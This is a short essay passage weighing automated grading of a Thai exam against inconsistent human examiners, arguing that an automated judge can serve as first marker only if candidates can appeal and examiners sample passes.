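In the Thai exam, a gap in the rules let one examiner give an answer 1 out of 10 and another give the same answer 8. On a three-question paper with a pass mark of 15 out of 30, that difference could decide whether a candidate passes. An automated judge might apply one reading of the rules to everyone, and without an appeal nobody would learn that qualified examiners disagree about it.

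Supporters of automated grading can fairly reply that human examiners disagree too, so a candidate's result may depend on who marks the paper. A judge that applies one interpretation consistently is fairer in that respect. If it also quotes its evidence, the candidate has more to challenge than a mark alone would give her.

This is a good argument for using a judge as the first marker, but only if candidates can appeal. The quotation helps a candidate only if she can see it and someone has the authority to change the result. Candidates rarely appeal against a pass, so the examiners would also have to check a random sample of passes.
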